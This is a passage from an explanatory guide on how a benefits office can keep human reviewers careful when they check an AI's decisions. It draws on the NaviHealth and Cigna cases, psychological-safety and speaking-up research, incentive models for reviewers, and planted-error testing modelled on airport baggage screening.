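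According to internal documents obtained by STAT, NaviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the target was less than 1%. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline, and that managers asked whether people who repeatedly departed from the algorithm needed retraining. One former case manager said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork.

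UnitedHealth said that NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the accounts of how managers enforced it come from a handful of former employees. Several of them thought the algorithm itself was useful and blamed how the company applied it.

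Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has let them argue that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. On 9 March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made these recommendations. It put off deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, which is the central dispute. On 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, so the case was still far from a verdict.

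The news outlet ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting ["biased and incomplete"] and said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

A federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx proceed in spring 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims concern unfair competition and Cigna's duties to its members, given its own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). A joint filing from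 August 2026 in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows both sides were still exchanging evidence.

Public agencies have applied similar pressure. The European Union's TechDispatch describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers were allowed to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many staff processed them without proper review.

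### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior, without being humiliated or punished. It is different from trust in the AI, and also from comfort or friendliness, because a psychologically safe team can still argue a lot.

In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing teams, organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors. Instead, teams that rated their managers and working relationships more highly had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, interviewed staff and found that they discussed mistakes more openly on the units with higher rates. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. With only eight teams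 and no count of undetected errors, the study could not prove this.

Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company measured psychological safety with survey statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Teams that scored higher on psychological safety asked for more feedback and discussed errors more, and teams that did this tended to perform better.

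Later research mostly supports this. A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, which combined 136 samples, linked psychological safety to more information sharing, more learning and better performance. Most of the underlying studies surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that good performance also makes teams feel safe. Sanner and Bunderson's 2015 meta-analysis found stronger links in work that depends on knowledge and learning. In 2023, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli reported that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance in routine jobs. Reviewing benefit files is partly routine, so the office should not assume that feeling safer will be enough to make reviewers careful.

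Edmondson's first study can also help managers interpret error reports. If caseworkers report twice as many AI errors after a new manager arrives, the AI may have got worse, or the caseworkers may have stopped hiding what they find. If the manager treats the increase as bad news, caseworkers will soon report fewer of the errors they find.

### Procedures that make speaking up a duty

Airlines addressed this problem by telling junior crew exactly when to object. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. After this and similar accidents, airlines developed **crew resource management**, training in how a crew communicates, shares work and makes decisions. The captain begins with a briefing that invites challenges. One pilot flies while the other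 monitors and calls out any departure from the plan, and the flying pilot has to respond. Afterwards, the crew discusses what went wrong.

Under the **two-challenge rule**, the monitoring pilot takes control if the flying pilot does not respond adequately to a concern stated twice. Hospitals teach a version in which a nurse or junior doctor who has raised a concern twice takes it to a supervisor or someone else with the authority to act.

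**Graded assertiveness** gives people words for each stage, so that they neither hint forever nor start with an accusation. One version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose a team leader wants to send a refusal today, but a caseworker thinks that the AI has counted a loan repayment as income. The caseworker could proceed as follows:

1. Probe: "Did you see that page 6 calls this deposit a repayment?"
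2. Alert: "I think the AI counted a loan repayment as income, so the refusal may be wrong."
3. Challenge: "Please don't send the letter until we've checked last year's statements."
4. Emergency: The caseworker puts the file on hold and sends it to the person responsible for disputed cases.

Caseworkers in an office rarely have to take over within seconds, so a hold is usually enough. It also keeps the disagreement from becoming a contest over who gives in first.

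Any worker in a Toyota factory who notices a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader for help. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. Most pulls don't stop the line. STAT reported that the executive in charge of NaviHealth drew his management philosophy from Toyota, but the former case managers described targets and audits, with no equivalent of the cord.

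In the benefits office, a caseworker might find the same misread pay date in three files on the morning after a model update. Overriding those three would leave the same mistake in everyone else's queue. If the caseworker had the right to stop the line, they could pause all refusals that depend on a pay date, and a named technical lead would have an hour to find the cause or confirm the pause.

### Trials of speaking-up training

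People usually like crew resource management training, but it is harder to show that it changes what they do. A 2006 review by Salas and colleagues found mostly positive reactions but mixed results for learning and behaviour, and could not establish whether the training made flying safer. A 2008 meta-analysis by O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on both attitudes and behaviour, but it included only 16 studies. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a trial could hardly detect a reduction, and aircraft and procedures improved over the same decades, which makes the training's effect hard to isolate.

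Two hospital studies that observed behaviour reached different results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule between two simulated operations. In the second, they challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. But the study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists, some of whom attended a 50-minute workshop before the simulation. The workshop made no clear difference to how they spoke up. Afterwards, participants said uncertainty about the problem and worry about repercussions had held them back.

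The randomised trial is the stronger test, although a longer course might have worked. Its result also makes sense if people already know what to say but expect to be punished for saying it. The office could teach its caseworkers the four steps in an afternoon, but they would still need to see how the first person to use them is treated. None of these studies involved an AI, which may be easier to contradict than a surgeon because it cannot take offence. However, a caseworker's manager could still take offence when the caseworker disagrees with the AI.

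### What the office can change

The European Union's TechDispatch argues that reviewers can exercise their authority only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system. This claim is mostly expert judgement supported by examples, as is much of the advice on organising a review (see the table).

| Choice | Rule in the benefits office | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to override | A caseworker can reject the AI's answer without a manager's approval | Expert judgement and cases such as the Polish one |
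| Protected time | Daily targets include time for challenges | Expert judgement, plus experiments in which time pressure increased the AI's influence |
| Escalation | Each shift has a named person who settles disputed files | Practice in aviation and hospitals; no direct test with AI |
| Replies | Every challenge gets a short answer within two working days | Expert judgement |
| Review of acceptances | Managers check accepted outputs as well as overrides | An inference from the evidence on unequal blame |

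Letting caseworkers override the AI without any check could increase mistaken overrides, which matter a great deal when the AI is right 96% of the time. The checklist provides some check by requiring caseworkers to cite a page and a rule for every decision, without making them ask permission. Requiring a manager's signature only for overrides would add a delay and an awkward conversation only when caseworkers disagree with the AI.

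Caseworkers also need to know what they are responsible for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They asked for clearer responsibilities and for contact with other reviewers. The workshops were small and did not test whether meeting these requests would help people catch more errors.

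**Protected time** depends on how the office sets its targets. A target of 30 files a day would leave no time for challenges, so each one would put the caseworker two and a half files behind. The target of 24 files a day calculated earlier allows for challenges, so caseworkers would not fall behind by making them. The office should also let caseworkers leave a file on hold without it counting as late.

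Escalation works only if someone responds, so each escalated file should go to a named person. With a shared mailbox, everyone can assume that someone else will deal with it. The named person should have the authority to reverse the decision and should not be responsible for clearing the queue, since that responsibility would give them a reason to side with the AI. If they are absent, the file should go to a named deputy and stay on hold until one of them replies.

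Replying to 50 challenges a week would take just over four hours at five minutes each. A useful reply gives the final decision and the evidence for it, such as "The April deposit was a repayment, so we approved the application and reported the error to the model team." If the caseworker was wrong, the reply should identify the fact they missed without treating a reasonable question as a failure. Reversals should be sent privately, because the tennis officials' behaviour suggests that people learn to avoid whichever mistake causes a scene.

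**Checking acceptances** takes more planning. In the office's original example, the reviewers overrode 30 right recommendations and accepted 20 wrong ones. A manager who examined only the overrides would find the 30 mistakes but miss the other 20, and might tell the team to trust the AI more. Those 20 are spread among 950 acceptances, so a random sample of 50 would contain only about one. The manager could find more by starting with accepted refusals that software had flagged for a mismatch with the payslip, or that applicants had successfully appealed. For each mistake, the manager should ask the same questions as for a mistaken override: what the caseworker saw, how much time they had and what would have helped them get it right.

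## Paying reviewers and holding them accountable for careful checking

Even if managers treat wrong overrides and wrong acceptances alike, accepting the AI's answer is less work than checking it. A caseworker on a fixed salary earns the same whether they read a file carefully or approve it at a glance. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this imbalance and proposed ways to correct it with pay. The models are useful for identifying schemes that would backfire, but few experiments have tested the proposals on people.

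### Why a rational reviewer accepts too much

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who knows exactly how accurate the AI is and how accurate they are themselves. The reviewer can accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. A right decision earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving takes effort that the reviewer values at λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the reviewer with probability P_H, the expected payoffs are:

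- accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good for the reviewer as solving if

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Because checking takes effort, the reviewer accepts the AI's decision even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than they are. If checking took no effort, they would accept it only when the AI was at least as accurate as they were.

The AI gets 85% of the office's 200 low-confidence recommendations right, and a caseworker who read these files properly might get 90% right. If a right decision is worth €2 to the caseworker, a wrong one costs them €3, and they value the effort of reading a file at €0.50, then accepting the AI's answer is worth €1.25 per file and reading is worth €1.00. They will therefore accept, leaving 30 errors where careful reading would have left 20. The difference between a right and a wrong decision is €5, so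 reading is worth the effort only if it raises accuracy by more than 0.50 / 5, or 10 percentage points. This means the caseworker will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Better information about the AI would not help, because the caseworker already knows how accurate it is.

The office could narrow the gap by making the check quicker, which lowers λ, or by raising the stakes. If the reward and the penalty were both five times as large, the gap would shrink to 2 points. Holstein and colleagues propose a third remedy, a bonus θ for each case that the reviewer solves alone and gets right. The reviewer then accepts if

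P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The gap disappears when θ = λ / P_H. In the example, that is a bonus of about €0.56. The caseworker would earn it on 90% of files, so on average it would offset the €0.50 of effort. Reading would then be worth €1.50 per file, more than accepting. The office would pay about €100 in bonuses on the 200 files and have ten fewer errors.

If the bonus is too large, caseworkers will solve files themselves even when the AI is more accurate. At €1, they would solve every file themselves unless the AI was right at least 98% of the time. In the full queue, the AI is right 96% of the time and the caseworkers 90%, so the office would be paying them to add errors. Setting the right amount is hard because λ and P_H differ between people and between files, and the office cannot observe either directly. It also cannot see whether someone has solved a case, only which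 button they pressed.

### An experiment with three pay schemes

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they chose to classify it, the AI's answer disappeared and they picked a category. The researchers selected ten photographs on which people tended to do better than the AI, ten on which the AI tended to do better, and ten on which neither had an advantage.

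One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second group earned 3p for every right answer, plus a flat 3p bonus if they had solved the photograph themselves. The third group also earned 3p for every right answer, plus a targeted 6p bonus, available only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Nobody could earn more than £1.80 under any scheme, so the schemes with bonuses paid less for correctly following the AI.

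| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people tended to do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Gave the AI's answer after choosing to solve | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people followed the AI, though probably by less than in the top row, where the averages give extra weight to people who nearly always or nearly never followed it. A simple average of the figures for the three sets of photographs is about 48% with no bonus, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

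Accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the flat bonus lowered it and the targeted bonus raised it, both with high statistical significance, but this is hard to reconcile with their effect sizes. Each change is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, differences of that size often arise by chance. Even the improvement from 49.9% to 57.3% on the photographs that suited people, about a quarter of a standard deviation, could be due to chance. If someone replicated that improvement with more participants, it would be the study's most useful result.

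The flat bonus also rewarded participants for copying the AI's answer. A participant who agreed with the AI could follow it and earn 3p, or choose "solve", enter the same answer and earn 6p. One participant wrote that when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The flat-bonus group finished the most photographs even though they chose to solve nearly all of them, which suggests that many of their answers took little thought. But not every matching answer was a copy. Someone who honestly solves every photograph will often agree with the AI, whereas people with no bonus had little reason to choose "solve" unless they doubted its answer. The rate of copying under the flat bonus was therefore below 45.4%.

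The benefits office could pay the bonus only for a first judgement that the caseworker records before the AI's answer appears, so that there is nothing to copy. A caseworker could still guess whichever answer is more common. If 70% of applications deserve approval, someone who always enters "approve" will collect 70% of the bonuses without opening a file.

### Paying for accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong

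The simplest alternative is to pay reviewers for being right, regardless of how they reach their decisions. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager may therefore delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and tolerate occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged.

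*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot observe. This effort costs the reviewer *c*(*e*) and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *q*(*e*). In the simplest version, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, so an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and costs the reviewer 0.125.

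Suppose the employer pays *R* for each right answer, and the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. That payoff is

*R* × (1 − *p* + *p* × *e*) − *e*²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*, so the reviewer stops at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per right answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If a caseworker values that effort at €0.50, as in the earlier example, these payments are €20 and €200.

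The reviewer would collect nearly all of this money by accepting every answer. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who makes no effort is right on 99% of files and one who makes an effort of 0.5 is right on 99.5%, so only the pay for the extra half a percentage point rewards effort. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe similar free-riding in investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises what the firm must pay.

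Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules have the same problem if they depend only on whether the submitted answers are right. Their theorem covers bonuses for high overall accuracy, checks on a random sample of answers, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. With a fixed payment per right answer, the cost grows in proportion to 1/*p*. For the wider class of rules and a risk-neutral reviewer, they prove only that the cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. The logarithm grows much more slowly, only doubling when *p* falls from 10% to 1%, but it still has no upper limit.

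The first of two conditions that matter here is that pay can never be negative. An employer who could fine a reviewer 50 for each missed error would get the same effort at an error rate of 1%. The fines would average only 0.25 per file, which a slightly higher salary could cover. But few people would take the job, because each fine would be 400 times the cost of the effort, and even a careful reviewer who missed one error would have to pay it.

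The proof of the wider theorem also requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows that the rate is 1% can do better with a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 files without a single mistake. In this example, this bonus would also produce an effort of 0.5, at an average cost of about 0.5 per file. But somebody would have to establish the right answer for all 100 files, which is the work the office hired the reviewer to do.

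### A bonus for catching planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for something the employer can verify cheaply. The employer turns a share *ρ* of the files into planted errors, whose right answers it already knows, and pays a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects. In the simple version of the model, the reviewer's payoff from the scheme is

*ρ* × *b* × *e* − *e*²/2

and the best effort is *e* = *ρb*. The AI error rate no longer appears. If 5% of files are planted errors and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1%. The reviewer cannot tell planted errors from ordinary files without checking, so they have to make the same effort on all of them.

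The table compares the two schemes at an effort of 0.5. It leaves out salaries and the cost of preparing planted errors, and the last column is approximate.

| AI error rate | Pay needed per right answer | Average accuracy pay per file | Average planted-error bonus per file | Planted-error bonuses per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4% | 12.5 | 12.25 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
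| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 | 50 |

The planted-error bonus is far cheaper, and its cost per file stays the same as the AI improves. But the cost per real error caught rises, because there are fewer to catch. At some point, careful review costs more than it is worth, however well the office designs the bonus.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates where that point lies. In his model, the longer someone checks a faulty piece of work, the likelier they are to find the fault. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI error rate is above

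*average time to find an error* / (*cost of missing it* − *cost of fixing it*)

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it causes 600 minutes of trouble, the threshold is 0.85%. The office's AI is wrong 4% of the time, so its files are worth checking, for just under eight minutes each according to the model. But for a caseworker who counts a missed error as only 100 minutes of trouble, the threshold is 5.6%, which is above the AI's error rate, so the caseworker has no reason to check.

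The office also needs evidence that a group of files has an error rate below the threshold before it stops reviewing that group. By Lijo's calculation, it would have to examine 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.85%. Reviewers who overestimate the AI check too little even when their incentives are sound. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told them the error rate was a tenth of its true value, they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave the true rate. People may respond less mechanically to a stated error rate.

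In a related model, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify AI output can lead rational workers to behave in sharply different ways. The same bonus might therefore lead one caseworker to check carefully while a slightly slower colleague still accepts everything.

A planted-error bonus also motivates careful checking less if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors. Their effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely they think it is to be a planted one. If that estimate falls from 5% to 2%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Reviewers who can spot every planted error at a glance will correct those, collect the bonus and make no effort on the other files. Yin and colleagues recommend planting mistakes that the AI has really made, since these look like its other output.

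Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers, programmed to respond to incentives according to the model. The simulations show that the scheme would save money if people behaved that way, but not whether they do.

### Bonuses that reward challenging everything

In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers never reject a correct answer. Real reviewers can challenge correct answers, and a bonus paid only for catching errors would encourage this.

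A bonus for catching planted errors can reward reviewers more for overriding every recommendation than for checking the files. With 5% planted errors and a bonus of 10 for each one caught, a reviewer who makes an effort of 0.5 earns 0.25 per file in bonuses, or 0.125 after subtracting 0.125 for the effort. A reviewer who overrides every recommendation without reading it catches every planted error and gains 0.5 per file, four times as much.

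The scheme therefore needs a deduction *d* for overriding a right output. If the office scores both kinds of override, a risk-neutral reviewer gains by overriding when

*chance that the AI is wrong* > *d* / (*b* + *d*)

An equal bonus and deduction suit a yes-or-no decision where both mistakes do equal harm. If wrongly refusing a family does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one, the reviewer should overturn a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong is above one in eleven. A bonus of 10 for each correct override and a deduction of 1 for each wrong one would produce that threshold. The scored files must include plenty of correct outputs as well as planted errors, or overriding everything would still pay.

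Deductions could also discourage reviewers from asking the questions that a good review depends on. The office can limit this by scoring only the final decision. Caseworkers would then risk a deduction for overriding a refusal on a hunch, but not for doubting a refusal, checking the bank statements and then confirming it.

### Tests of stakes and accountability

All these models assume that more effort catches more errors. Experiments with real people suggest that this depends on the task.

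Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. Of the 85 people in the first experiment, 40 received fixed pay. The other 45 lost $0.80 of a possible $2 bonus for each mistake on half of the reviews, and $0.10 of a possible $1 bonus for each mistake on the other half.

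Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus at risk, no better than chance. People's use of the advice differed slightly with the stakes. With $0.80 at stake, they switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right and they were wrong. With $0.10 at stake, they gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than people on fixed pay. In a second experiment, with 76 people and an explanation beside each prediction, the low stakes again led people to give up right answers for wrong advice more often, and the high stakes had no clear benefit.

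The accuracy figures do not support the claim in the paper's subtitle that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. The task may explain why, since people who cannot tell a fake review from a real one gain nothing by trying harder. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a task that people could do. They offered some of their fact-checking raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences where the AI fact-checker had low confidence, accuracy among raters with no AI help was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Among raters who saw quotations, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The bonus did seem to make raters spend longer on each sentence, so they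 may have tried harder without becoming much more accurate.

The bonus may also have helped raters who worked without AI. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, these raters were right about 61% of the time without the bonus and 67% with it, though the difference was barely significant and was one of several comparisons. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed wrong ones even with the bonus. The 80% threshold for earning the bonus may have weakened its effect, because a rater who expects to get about 70% right has little to gain from small improvements.

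Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where checking needed no special knowledge. Together, these studies suggest that money helps when reviewers already know how to find the error and only need a reason to look. Before offering a bonus, an office can test this by having caseworkers review some old files at their usual pace and similar ones with twice the time. If they catch no more errors with the extra time, a bonus would be wasted, and they need better evidence or training instead.

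**Accountability** means that people expect to have to explain their decisions to someone. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This is the most direct evidence that accountability can make people check a machine, though the aid was much simpler than a modern AI.

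An earlier study by the same research group, published in 1998, tested professional pilots. Telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been the more careful pilots anyway. Professionals may already feel responsible for their work, so telling them they are accountable adds little.

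A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain to a well-informed person, whose opinion they do not know, how they reached a decision. When people know that opinion, they tend to adopt it. NaviHealth case managers who had to explain each departure from the algorithm were accountable, but in a way that encouraged them to agree with it.

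### What the office could pay for

The office should first end any pay arrangement that rewards caseworkers for accepting AI outputs quickly. If caseworkers earn €4 per file, a 30-minute challenge would cost them €10 in lost earnings. Pay should not depend on the number of challenges either, since caseworkers could meet any quota by challenging correct outputs.

A fixed salary with regular discussions of past files is the safest starting point. Each month, a manager could choose six of a caseworker's files at random, including both acceptances and overrides, and ask how the caseworker reached each decision. Neither of them should know yet whether the decisions were right, so that they focus on what the caseworker checked. At ten minutes per file, this would take an hour per caseworker. Caseworkers should know about the discussions in advance but not which files will come up.

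The office could then try a bonus for catching planted errors. At a rate of 5%, a queue of 240 files a week would include 12 planted errors. Reading them at 12 minutes each would take 2.4 hours, so the office would have to drop 12 ordinary files or find the extra time. With the figures used above, the bonus would be €40 per catch, or about €240 a week if caseworkers caught half. The €40 figure rests on a guess that careful reading costs a caseworker €0.50 of effort, so the office might start with €10 and see whether the catch rate changes.

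If caseworkers catch more planted errors but also override more correct outputs, the deduction is too small. If they catch more planted errors but no more real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the planted ones. If nothing changes, the office can end the bonus and spend the money on caseworkers' time instead.

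## Planting known errors to test reviewers and compare designs

An office can estimate how many AI errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, and research on the results shows how many planted errors a fair score requires and what can make the score misleading.

### Threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. Screeners who suspect a threat press a button, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a projected image. If it was, they examine the bag again without the projection; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software also records each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they find. European rules require extra training for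 screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

Airports also hope the projections will improve detection by making threats less rare (to counter the prevalence effect) and by giving screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 projected images and 728 screeners, to find out whether the screeners' scores were reliable. Some images are easier than others, so one screener can score higher than another by luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, so at a reliability of 0.7, luck accounts for the other 30%.

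To estimate reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's images into two random halves and checked how well the hit rates in the two halves agreed. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90%. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of images, and it matched the airport's data well:

*new reliability* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

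Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the new number of images divided by the old one. Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = *target* × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × (1 − *target*))

To get from 0.7 to 0.8, *k* has to be 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71, so a screener needs about 171 images. The table applies the same calculation to the benefits office, where two caseworkers share 12 planted errors a week.

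| Reliability | Planted images needed | Bags screened, if 2.9% have a projection | Weeks for a caseworker who gets six planted errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | about 3,450 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 171 | about 5,900 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 386 | about 13,300 | 64 |

The 2.9% rate comes from the airport in the study. The number of weeks is only a rough guide, because caseworkers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do.

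Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups, while a score with consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. After a month, a caseworker would have seen about 24 planted errors, which by the same formula gives their score a reliability of about 0.36. Most of the difference between two caseworkers' scores would then be due to luck. The office could use a month of results to decide which mistakes to cover in training, but the scores would be too unreliable for deciding who gets a warning.

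Reliability also depends on difficulty. In the first six months of the study, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. By then the average hit rate was above 90%, so screeners' scores could not differ much. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers compared it with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners with higher hit rates passed these tests more often, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. For a screener who would otherwise pass 79% of the tests, the study's average, an increase of one standard deviation means passing about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues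 had found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another, so the larger study considerably strengthens the case for the method.

Screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real ones, so a 90% hit rate on planted threats doesn't mean a screener will find 90% of real weapons. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners or seeing whether detection has changed over time.

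The airport's data also leave out false alarms. The system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for something like an oversized bottle rather than a suspected weapon. An office that copied this method exactly would learn its catch rate but not its false-challenge rate.

### Planted threats that look artificial

Some projected images look wrong because a bomb seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, for example, or lies at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images from an airport. They judged that 24% had visual flaws of this kind, 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon where nobody would try to hide one, and 34% had at least one of these problems.

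Such flaws could make scores too high, and they could do harm if screeners learned to look for odd images instead of weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much the flaws affect detection by giving the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated screening task. Threats that lined up poorly with the other items in the bag were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the alignment problem, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

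This small difference suggests that planted errors need not be perfect to be useful. But the finding covers only one kind of flaw at one airport, and a text document can reveal a planted error in other ways. Suppose the office's software changes a correct "approve" to "refuse" and nothing else on the screen. The screen then shows a recommendation to refuse beside an income figure that is below the limit. The AI would never produce that combination, so a caseworker could spot the planted error without opening the payslip.

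### Making planted errors for AI review

The simplest planted error, and the kind Yin and colleagues recommend, is a real AI mistake shown to a reviewer who has not seen it before. An office can instead alter correct outputs. It can make as many of these as it needs, of any kind, but they have to resemble the AI's real mistakes.

A less obvious weakness of past errors is that they may be easier to find than other errors, because someone has already found them. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested people and AI critics on two sets of faulty code written by ChatGPT for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. One set had bugs that a person had already noticed during ordinary work, and the other had subtle bugs that contractors had inserted and documented. The naturally occurring bugs were typically easier to find. The inserted bugs were more severe, but they did not represent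 the mistakes ChatGPT usually made.

A benefits office that planted only the errors its caseworkers had caught would overestimate its catch rate. It should also plant errors that caseworkers missed, which it can find by checking successful appeals and having someone redo a random sample of accepted files from scratch. It can then alter AI outputs to create kinds of error it hasn't found in real files.

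When the office alters an output, it should change everything that would be different if the AI had made the mistake. For the family with €400 of back pay, the AI's income figure has to become €2,650, and the written rationale has to use it. The office should then rerun its automatic checks. If the payslip check flags 60% of real errors, as in the earlier example, it should flag about 60% of the planted ones too, because a test in which it flagged all of them would be too easy.

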